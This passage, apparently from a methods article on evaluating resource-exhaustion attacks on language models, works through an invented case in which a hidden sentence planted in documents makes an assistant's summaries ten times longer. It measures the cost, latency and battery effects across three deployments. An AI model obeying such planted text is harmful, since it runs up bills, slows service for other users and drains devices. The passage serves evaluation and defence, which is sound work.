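GPU utilisation is a poor substitute for measuring energy use. NVIDIA's standard reading is the share of time in which the GPU was running any work, so it can be near 100 percent during decode while much of the chip waits for data. Ma and colleagues found that an H200 often drew less than half of its 700-watt limit during decode.

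The list by Zhang and colleagues is easier to follow and would make studies more comparable, because everyone would report similar numbers. But a study could report all of them and still use an unfair baseline or an unrealistic attacker. The five items by Gu and colleagues address those problems, though they let researchers choose different metrics and don't require energy measurements either. A tester can use the five items to describe the experiment and then choose the metrics that match the claimed harm.

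### One attack, three verdicts

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher claims that a hidden sentence in a document makes an assistant's summaries ten times as long. The attacker can add text to documents but has no access to the model. In tests on 100 documents, each summarized with and without the sentence, average output rises from 400 tokens to 4,000 when the sentence is present. No summary reaches the 8,000-token output limit.

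The token factor of 10 is sound, but it doesn't yet show harm. Three organisations use the assistant, and each sets a threshold before testing:

| Deployment | Possible victim | Threshold for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Metered API | The company that pays for the tokens | Monthly bill rises by at least 10 percent |
| Busy shared server | Other users | Their P99 TTFT exceeds 2 seconds |
| Battery-powered device | The person using it | The battery runs out before the end of a shift |

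**Metered API.** The company summarises 20,000 documents a month, each with 6,000 input tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a clean summary costs 2.4 cents and an attacked one costs 7.8 cents, or 3.25 times as much. If 1 percent of the documents contain the sentence, the attack adds 200 × 5.4 cents = $10.80 to a monthly bill of $480, an increase of 2.3 percent, so the claim of financial harm fails. The claim would succeed if more than about 4.4 percent of the documents contained the sentence. The attacked summaries also take longer, but nobody is waiting for them because they run overnight.

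**Busy shared server.** Here the attacker uploads the documents from several accounts. The server can generate 5,000 tokens per second within its latency limits, and 10 ordinary requests per second use 4,000 of them. The attacker adds 12 requests a minute, or 0.2 per second, which need another 800 tokens per second. Utilisation rises from 80 to 96 percent. The operator compares this with a run that has 12 extra ordinary requests a minute:

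| Run | Utilisation | Other users' P99 TTFT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 80% | 0.5 s |
| With 12 extra ordinary requests a minute | 82% | 0.6 s |
| With 12 attack requests a minute | 96% | 6.0 s |

The attack does real harm at this load, and nearly all of it comes from the length of the answers. At night, when ordinary traffic is half as heavy, the same attack raises utilisation to only 56 percent, and P99 TTFT stays at 0.5 seconds.

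An output limit of 1,000 tokens would reduce daytime utilisation under attack to 84 percent and P99 TTFT to 0.7 seconds. But 3 percent of ordinary answers are longer than that, so the limit would cut off 18 ordinary answers a minute, more than the number of attack requests. The operator would do better to limit each new account's total tokens and then test how many accounts an attacker would need to get around that limit.

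Field engineers use a battery-powered handheld device that runs a small model locally. Its battery holds 15 watt-hours, or 54,000 joules. Measurements of the whole device show that it uses 300 joules for a clean summary and 2,500 for an attacked one. The energy factor is 8.3, slightly below the token factor because reading the document takes the same energy in both cases.

An engineer summarises 40 documents per shift, which normally takes 12,000 joules. Everything else on the device takes 27,000, leaving 15,000 joules to spare. Each attacked document uses an extra 2,200, so the battery runs out early if at least 7 of the 40 documents contain the sentence. This would almost never happen with 1 percent of documents affected, but it could easily happen if the attacker could edit the equipment manuals that every engineer uses.

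An output limit of 1,000 tokens would reduce the energy used for an attacked summary to about 670 joules. The battery would then last the whole shift even if all 40 documents contained the sentence, but all 40 summaries could be incomplete.
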